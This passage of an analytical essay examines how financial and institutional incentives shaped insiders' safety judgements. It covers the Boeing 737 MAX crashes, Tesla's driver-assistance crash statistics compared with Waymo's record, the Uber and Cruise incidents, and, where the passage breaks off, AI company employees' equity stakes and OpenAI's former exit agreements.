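In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing also did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed.

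A separate alert should have warned crews when the two sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, realised what was happening and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser motor. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log.

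The next day the same aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 on board.

### What people inside Boeing believed

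Some Boeing engineers had asked the right questions. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but made an exception for the possibility that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer far out of position. That is close to what happened in both crashes. The colleague was writing privately to another engineer, so the reply looks like a sincere misjudgement.

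Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign. He told the House committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. If this is true, Teal was confident because he lacked information that his engineers had. But he gave this account after two crashes, when he had good reason to say he had not known.

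Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. In November 2016 he messaged a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The word "unknowingly" suggests he had believed his earlier statements. But two months later he again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of pilots' training material. His lawyers said the message described problems with the simulator, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

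In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that the workforce was exhausted and that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". He recommended a pause in production. The programme head replied that quality came before schedule, but production kept speeding up, and Pierson retired years earlier than he had planned. His decision to leave suggests that he meant what he wrote. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems he described contributed to either crash.

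### The price of simulator training

Boeing told airlines that pilots who already flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. In 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

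This goal influenced both what Boeing built and how it described the plane. At a 2013 meeting, staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Managers also rejected a computed airspeed reading that could have helped pilots when a sensor failed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. An engineer who had argued for it later wrote that his manager told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things".

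In 2017 Forkner talked a foreign airline out of simulator training, and that December he told a colleague that such work saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". News reports later identified the airline as Lion Air.

The sums involved suggest that Boeing's leaders did not expect a disaster. The grounding that followed the crashes cost the company roughly $20 billion. Even if Boeing had cared only about money, avoiding training to save $400 million would have made sense only if doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by less than 2 percentage points. Savings with other airlines would raise that threshold. Individual managers had less reason to think that far ahead, and both Teal and the programme's general manager had moved to other jobs before the first crash.

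### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

The FAA delegates many of its checks to the manufacturer's employees, who are called authorized representatives. They often know the aircraft better than a government inspector could, but they have a conflict of interest because Boeing pays them while they act for the regulator.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed more than 520 of these employees. Thirty-nine percent said they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. When a member of Congress asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. But employees can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to. The survey measured perceived pressure, so it does not show how often anyone approved a design against their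 own judgement.

The House committee found that at least four authorized representatives knew about the ten-second test and that none told the FAA. FAA rules did not require all such disclosures. The representatives may have feared the consequences or thought the result did not matter.

The FAA's own staff described similar problems. In a draft survey from 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report them.

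### Nineteen weeks between the crashes

Before the first crash, Boeing's engineers could sincerely have believed that pilots would handle a false activation. The months after the crash are a better test of motivated reasoning, because Boeing and the FAA then had strong evidence that something was wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–7 November 2018 | Boeing and the FAA warn pilots about faulty sensor readings without naming MCAS |
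| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines after they ask about it |
| December | An FAA analysis predicts more crashes, and Boeing tells the FAA that it did not repeat its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign |
| 30 January 2019 | Boeing proposes that pilots need only read about MCAS |
| 1 March | The FAA warns that this may not be enough |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |
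| 13 March | The FAA grounds the MAX, after China, the European Union and Canada |

The December analysis assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody fixed the problem, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). These accidents would kill more than 2,900 people. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. He accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

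The forecast implied a much smaller risk over a few months. If 4,800 aircraft flew for 45 years, 15.4 accidents would mean one for every 14,000 aircraft-years. If an average of 300 MAXs were in service between the two crashes, they would have flown for about 108 aircraft-years, with roughly a 0.8 percent chance of a second crash. An official who expected Boeing to fix the software soon could have found that acceptable. But each predicted crash would kill about 190 people, so waiting meant accepting about 1.5 expected deaths.

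By the time of the grounding, the MAX had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, compared with one fatal crash per 10 million for its predecessor, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. A plane as safe as its predecessor would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of crashing at least twice in a million flights. The FAA initially said it lacked the data to justify a grounding, then grounded the MAX after identifying similarities between the two flights that crashed.

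Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast. He also did not know about the ten-second test, which had been in the news for more than a month. He can't have discounted evidence he had never seen, but avoiding bad news can also be a form of motivated reasoning.

Boeing's confidence is harder to explain by a lack of information. In January 2019 the company told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still "valid" and that MCAS did not affect flight safety. If knowledge explained insiders' views, Boeing should have been among the first to worry. But it was arguing for cheaper training, and admitting doubt could have exposed it to lawsuits. It is therefore unclear from the letter whether the people who wrote it believed what they said.

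### Blaming the pilots

In April 2019 Muilenburg said that the pilots had not "completely" followed procedures. The next month Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency. In September the journalist William Langewiesche argued in the New York Times Magazine that poor airmanship was decisive.

People had good reason to question the airlines. The European Union had banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016. Investigators rejected a Lion Air mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair because they showed a different plane. The captain of the Ethiopian flight had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later complained that Ethiopia's final accident report paid too little attention to the crew's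 performance. Ethiopia's investigators had a possible conflict of interest because they worked for the government that owned the airline.

But the captains of both flights that crashed had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had help from a third pilot, and Boeing's test pilot had been slow to react. A repair company in Florida had rebuilt the faulty Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the company's certificate. Anyone who blamed Indonesian maintenance without mentioning the Florida company applied a double standard.

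Dan Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, called the claim about US-trained pilots "presumptuous and not supported by fact". Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, also defended the crews. As pilots, both men had a professional identity of their own to protect.

Blaming the airline was more reasonable after one crash than after two. Suppose someone was 80 percent sure that Lion Air's failings were the main cause of the first crash. They put the chance of a similar crash at another airline within five months at 1 percent if they were right, and 10 percent if the aircraft's design was mainly to blame. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, their confidence should have fallen to about 29 percent.

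National pride may explain why some people changed their beliefs less than that. In *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA told Congress that the United States had the world's safest air transport system and that both accidents had happened "outside the United States". Both statements could be true and still direct attention away from the American design. But people who trusted American regulators because of their record might have said the same without wanting to protect their country's reputation.

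*Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels* (Finn, 2026) reports that Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court in August 2026. This is only indirect evidence of what Boeing's executives believe, since companies can accept legal responsibility to shorten a trial.

### Pay, share buybacks and safety

Critics often argue that Boeing neglected safety to please its shareholders. Between 2013 and early 2019, the company spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares. A buyback leaves fewer shares, each with a larger claim on future profits, which tends to benefit executives paid in shares. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing also rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping the aircraft on schedule. In 2012, it had cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing on the aircraft to save money.

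The claim that buybacks or share-based pay made the MAX less safe is an inference. The recorded decisions about MCAS were based on training costs and schedules, which would have mattered even if Boeing had paid everyone in cash. The buybacks also show that Boeing could have afforded a safer design, so they are better evidence of its priorities than of a shortage of money. Testing whether share-based pay affected safety would require comparing managers who faced similar decisions but held different amounts of stock.

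The courts have not settled the question. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that shareholders who accused Boeing of putting profit before safety could not sue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). A Delaware court dismissed a separate suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for safety problems (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*). Delaware law makes such suits hard to win, so the dismissal does not show that the board oversaw safety well.

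### Boeing's account

Boeing maintained that it had followed the FAA's rules when it certified the MAX, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft review in February 2019. Boeing had used the accepted assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and it regarded a false MCAS activation as a kind of stabilizer fault for which pilots already had a procedure. It blamed a supplier's software for the alert that did not work. Muilenburg acknowledged mistakes but told Congress that competitive pressure "never, never takes priority over safety".

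Boeing's engineers could sincerely have believed much of this, since following an accepted rule can make a design seem safer than it is. But the company's own test contradicted the four-second assumption. Boeing had missed the problem with the alert when it tested the supplier's software in 2015.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. To avoid prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted Forkner, the only one of the two to stand trial.

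### The door plug and what followed

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel during assembly and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. In 2025 it blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of those workers, and criticised the FAA's supervision. This accident was much closer to what Pierson had warned about than the earlier crashes were.

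In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes published 27 findings about Boeing. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Staff doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had restructured the management of its authorized representatives, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them.

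According to ArcaMax, prosecutors decided soon after the door-plug accident that Boeing had violated its 2021 agreement. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a later deal in which Boeing would have pleaded guilty. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The consultant therefore depends on Boeing for work while judging its conduct.

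The government argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the families' appeals (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

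The FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month after the door-plug accident and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. According to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), the agency certified the smallest version, the MAX 7, in August 2026, and safety requirements that Congress introduced after the crashes had prolonged the process.

In September 2025 the FAA also began letting Boeing's employees certify some finished planes again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This arrangement could show whether working for Boeing affects an inspector's judgement. If the planes were similar from week to week, and airlines later found more defects in those that Boeing's employees had approved, those employees were probably more lenient than the FAA's inspectors.

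## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Drivers who use a car's driving software risk their lives on it, so their use of it is better evidence of how safe they believe it is than a survey answer. But someone who trusts the software while watching the road may not trust it to drive unsupervised.

### Who is driving

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road, ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems in the cars Tesla sells. A self-driving car needs nobody to watch the road. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis, which drive themselves within chosen areas.

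Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its case for European approval of FSD, points out that a car's automation level describes who is responsible for the driving, not how capable the software is. A good record under supervision can therefore hide poor software. In North America, cars using FSD had about one crash that set off an airbag or similar restraint for every 5 million miles in the first ten months of 2025. That record could come from software that made a crash-causing mistake every 5,000 miles with drivers who caught 999 in 1,000, or from software that made one every 500,000 miles with drivers who caught nine in ten. Without a driver, the more error-prone software would crash 100 times as often as the other. Even with a driver, it would crash five times as often as before if people came to trust it so much that they caught only 995 mistakes in 1,000.

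### What owners say

In Bloomberg's 2019 survey of Model 3 owners, 61 percent were "very satisfied" with Autopilot's safety and 1 percent were dissatisfied, Business Insider reported. Owners who described bad experiences still said Autopilot made them safer overall, according to CleanTechnica's *90% Of Tesla Model 3 Owners Tell Bloomberg Tesla Autopilot Makes Them Safer* (2019). Six owners said it had contributed to a collision. More than 90 percent of owners felt safer with Autopilot and 13 percent said it had put them in danger, so at least 3 percent, or nearly a quarter of those who reported danger, must have said both. The true share could be much higher. The survey could not include anyone who had died in a crash, and it would have missed most people who disliked the car enough to sell it.

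Interviews suggest that trust grows with use. One driver in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* called FSD "much better than me driving", and another drove perhaps one mile of a 600-mile trip by hand. A third felt nervous when returning to manual driving. In *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a Tesla driver who had sometimes felt unsafe enough to intervene still grew more comfortable over time.

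A lack of crashes can't justify much of this trust. Suppose an owner drives 12,000 miles a year and thinks two serious crash rates are equally likely for the software, one every 5 million miles or one every 2 million. A year without a crash should raise their confidence in the better rate from 50 percent to only 50.1 percent. Drivers learn more from how often they have to intervene, because interventions are far more common than crashes. An owner who expected to intervene every day but did so only once a month could reasonably trust the software more, but would still know little about its risk of rare, fatal mistakes.

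### How crash comparisons mislead

Tesla's executives have made strong safety claims that its owners could not check. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was 10 times safer. The board's chair repeated the figure at the November meeting where shareholders approved Elon Musk's new pay package. At the same meeting, Musk used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes.

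Reuters published an investigation of these claims in May 2026, and Carrier Management reprinted it. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters, and ten said the resulting report amounted to misleading marketing. Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions.

One fault was that Tesla counted only severe crashes for its own cars. Suppose a Tesla crashes as often as the average car, and police record 100 crashes for each over the same distance. About 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Comparing the Tesla's 18 airbag crashes with the average car's 100 crashes of all kinds would make the Tesla look 82 percent safer.

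Tesla made a similar but smaller mistake when it compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both. Teslas using FSD or Autopilot then travelled about three times as far between crashes as the national average, rather than 10 times. Benedetti added that this did not mean the software was three times safer, because Tesla's method had other flaws.

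Tesla's European document allows a fairer comparison because it separates road types and gives figures for Teslas that people drove themselves. The table shows crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, per million miles, in North America from January to October 2025. Newer Teslas have features such as automatic emergency braking, which the older ones lack.

| Type of road | Older Teslas, driven manually | Newer Teslas, driven manually | Teslas using FSD |
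|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Main roads | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Busy town streets | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Local streets | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Newer Teslas with a person driving had 58 percent fewer of these crashes per mile on highways than on all roads. A system that was only as safe as those drivers would therefore look 58 percent safer if a company used it only on highways and compared it with manual driving on all roads. FSD also drives more of its miles on highways, 63 percent compared with 46 percent for newer Teslas driven manually.

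The age of the cars matters just as much. The average Tesla is about four years old, while the average American vehicle is almost 13. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," the engineer Phil Koopman told Reuters. In Tesla's own figures, newer cars driven manually had 57 percent fewer serious crashes per mile than older ones.

The apparent safety benefit of FSD depends heavily on which cars and roads it is compared with. Teslas using FSD had 83 percent fewer serious crashes per mile than older Teslas driven manually, but 61 percent fewer than newer ones. Adjusting the newer cars' crash rate to match FSD's mix of roads reduces the difference to 49 percent.

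Even that figure may be too high, because drivers decide when to use the software. Suppose a person has 0.2 serious crashes per million miles on easy roads and 1 on hard roads, while the software has 0.3 on easy roads. If the person uses the software on all the easy roads and drives manually only on the hard ones, the software will appear 70 percent safer than manual driving, although it is 50 percent more dangerous than the person on easy roads. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, a 2023 interview study of Tesla users, found that people switch the software off when they expect it to fail or think conditions such as bad weather don't suit it. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that they are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

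Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, whereas federal rules require companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. The five-second rule includes many crashes that follow last-moment takeovers, but it excludes a crash that happens ten seconds after a driver takes over because FSD can't handle the situation.

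Tesla reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles in Europe with FSD and had no collisions due to the software. By the rule of three, that rules out only rates of such collisions above about 3.8 per million miles. That limit is more than seven times the serious-crash rate of newer Teslas driven manually in North America.

Tesla says the Dutch vehicle authority took part in a months-long audit of its collision data, so the underlying counts deserve some trust. They are consistent with a supervised system that roughly halves serious crashes, but also with one that has a much smaller benefit. Outside researchers can't determine which is right because Tesla keeps the detailed crash data secret.

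### What former staff saw

Reuters also interviewed nine former data labellers, who had watched video from customers' cars and marked it up to train the software. Seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them. "We have all seen it fail," one said. They described cars that hit animals without braking, failed to pull over for emergency vehicles and nearly hit children. A former engineer who had reviewed crash data for years also rejected Tesla's safety claims.

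Some labellers said they had spent months preparing the software for particular streets before Tesla began its robotaxi trial in Austin in 2025, although Musk had said the software did not need detailed local maps. Screens in their office showed the distance between drivers' interventions, which went "up and down like the stock market".

The labellers' view was distorted too, because they saw failures much more often than any driver would. Tesla's figures imply 382 serious FSD crashes in ten months, or more than one a day. A labeller who reviewed all of them would see a serious crash every working day, but an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year at the same crash rate would have one about every 400 years. The labellers knew how the software failed, but they could not tell from their clips how rarely it did. Managers also controlled which clips each labeller saw, so some may have missed the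 worst ones.

The former staff may not be typical of their colleagues, since people who distrust a product are more likely to leave and to talk to a journalist. Reuters did not see the videos. But the labellers' evidence is directly relevant to whether FSD could drive without supervision, because they saw what the software did before a person corrected it.

### What regulators and a jury found

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, and in 59 that time was at least five seconds. In another set of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

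NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention and that its name might lead people to trust it too much. In its summary of the case, the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had recalled the software in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings, and NHTSA later began investigating whether the recall was enough. In these crashes, some people who trusted the system with their lives had stopped watching the road, but the crashes do not show how Autopilot's crash rate compares with that of manual driving.

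Regulators are also examining FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thought limits in Tesla's data might have led to under-reporting. It escalated the investigation in March 2026 and was still asking Tesla for information in July, as its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows. A separate investigation, begun in October 2025, concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

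The best-known court case concerns Tesla's Autopilot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's cruise control.

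In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits the total to $172 million, but the plaintiffs dispute this, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The trial judge upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal.

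Tesla has appealed, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have made the same request, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The victims had not chosen to rely on Autopilot, so an owner's willingness to risk their own life is not evidence that people outside the car have accepted the risk.

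### Uber and Cruise

Staff at two other developers failed to act on danger or to report it fully. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car with a safety operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

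The NTSB found that the immediate cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving division had no corporate safety plan or dedicated safety manager, supervised its operators poorly, and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The division had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

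Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, emailed executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents, the technology news site The Information later reported. The email suggests that a lack of warnings was not Uber's main problem. It doesn't show whether the executives disbelieved Miller, expected to fix the faults in time, or had not yet considered his warning.

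In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's staff tried to show officials the full video, but poor internet connections interfered with some of the showings, and nobody told the officials that the car had dragged her.

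Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found that leaders had been preoccupied with correcting false news reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident. Group loyalty seems to have affected both what people thought worth mentioning and what they were willing to say. The firm did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators, but it was working for Cruise, so this conclusion calls for some caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month.

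### Waymo's safety record

Despite such cases, evidence from Waymo suggests that self-driving cars can be safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 82 percent fewer causing any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle involved.

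Waymo's cars were in about 3 serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have been in about 58. A difference that large is almost impossible to explain by chance. But at the national death rate, human drivers would have caused only about 3 deaths over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison of death rates.

Waymo avoids several of the faults in Tesla's comparison. Nobody in the car can take over when the software can't handle a situation, and Waymo counts the same kinds of crash for its cars and for human drivers. It also weights the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. The weighting matters because human drivers' adjusted rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

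The remaining choices do not seem large enough to remove the benefit:

- Waymo adjusts the human injury figures for an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.
- If human drivers everywhere crashed as rarely as those in Phoenix, the city with the lowest human rate, Waymo's overall injury rate would still be about 66 percent lower.
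- The human figures include old cars. If human drivers had 57 percent fewer crashes, like the newer Teslas in the table, Waymo's cars would still have about 89 percent fewer crashes that set off their own airbags.

Waymo's researchers have a conflict of interest, since they work for the company they are assessing. But they have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company lets anyone download the data. The insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars, and found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Waymo staff helped write that study, so it is not fully independent, but insurance claims are a different kind of evidence from police reports.

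Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's safety record limited because its cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A good average can also fail to show particular faults. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo also overstates its case when it says that at least 841 people "avoided injuries they otherwise would have sustained". That number is an estimate of how many more injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or ridden with an unusually careful driver.

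The AAA and J.D. Power surveys found that many people still fear self-driving cars, but some of them may have been thinking of other companies' cars, such as Uber's or Cruise's, rather than Waymo's.

### Why drivers ask more of machines

People may also distrust self-driving cars because they think highly of their own driving. In 2019 the psychologist Michael Nees surveyed American drivers online and found that most rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in them, buy them or allow them on public roads. A car only slightly safer than the average driver would therefore not meet their standard.

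Drawing on surveys published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan proposed two causes of people's very high safety demands of self-driving cars. The first is people's belief that they drive better than average. The second is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement even when it is as good as a person's. Either could make someone reject a car that would protect them.

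Believing that you drive better than average is not always a mistake. Suppose nine drivers each have one crash per million miles and a tenth, who often drives drunk, has 11. The average is two, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would be 25 percent safer than the average driver. If such cars replaced all ten drivers, there would be fewer crashes, but the nine careful drivers would be in more danger, so they could reasonably refuse to ride in one.

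This argument is much weaker against Waymo. By the company's figures, its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average on the roads where they operate, which makes them safer there than any driver less than five times as safe as average. Someone who believes they are twice as safe as average, and wants a machine to be twice as safe again, is asking for a 75 percent reduction, which is less than Waymo reports.

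Tesla's keenest users, by contrast, seem not to overrate their own skill, as with the driver who called FSD "much better than me driving." People who doubt their driving may be more likely to use the software, or using it may lower their confidence, as it apparently did for the driver who became nervous at the wheel.

### Who was nearest the truth

The former staff were nearer the truth than Tesla's executives about whether its software could drive without supervision. They had seen the mistakes that drivers usually corrected, and some said that expanding the robotaxi service safely could take years. Musk predicted in July 2025 that the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year, but nearly a year after the service launched in Austin, Tesla had only about 50 robotaxis there. The fleet has grown since. In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's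 robotaxis of speeding in school zones, and it estimated that about 1,000 vehicles were affected (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

Owners were probably right that an attentive person using FSD is at least as safe as the same person driving manually, though the evidence is not strong enough to be sure. They were wrong when they treated a supervised system as one that could drive itself. Their personal stake did not prevent this mistake, because they could not learn from their own driving how rare the worst failures were.

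Nobody has measured what Tesla's investors believed about safety. Those who believed the claim that FSD was 10 times safer were further from the truth than most owners, who claimed only that Autopilot made them safer. Other investors may have doubted the figure but bought shares anyway, because they expected the software to improve or expected others to believe the figure.

The public was right to doubt that a Tesla could safely drive itself, but people who also doubted Waymo were wrong. Robotaxi riders judged Waymo's safety more accurately than people who had never ridden in one, although a few uneventful trips could not have shown them that it was safer than a human driver. The best evidence was crash records that outsiders could check, which Waymo has published and Tesla has not.

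## Employees, evaluators and critics of AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of Waymo's crash record for the gravest harms people fear from AI. Outsiders therefore depend on the judgement of people who work on the models or study them closely, and nearly all of them have a stake in whether AI is judged safe.

### What employees stand to gain

In the five years to June 2026, early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares privately, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI's staff received more than $9 billion through at least eight sales. Anthropic, a younger company, arranged its first such sale in May 2025.

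Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026 at an offer price of $83. At that price, staff options and stock units covered shares worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). These figures are before tax and before the price option holders must pay for their shares, and a few very large holdings probably raise the average. An employee with the average holding would still lose about $439,000 if the share price fell by 1 percent.

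Anthropic staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put the number of shares that could be sold that day at up to 315 million, including those of former staff, officers and directors other than the founders. These shares would have been worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Other locked-up shares can be sold in batches from 15 December, with the last becoming available about a year later.

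Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts that people who can't yet sell their shares have the strongest motive to discount bad news. Anthropic set the dates when employees could sell in advance, so researchers could ask the same employees to estimate a risk before and after each date. If their estimates of danger rose as soon as they could sell, holding the shares had probably been lowering those estimates. The comparison would have to include everyone who was free to sell, whether or not they sold, because the most worried employees might be the most likely to sell.

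### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox, who found that the promise lasted for life and that former staff could not admit it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide.

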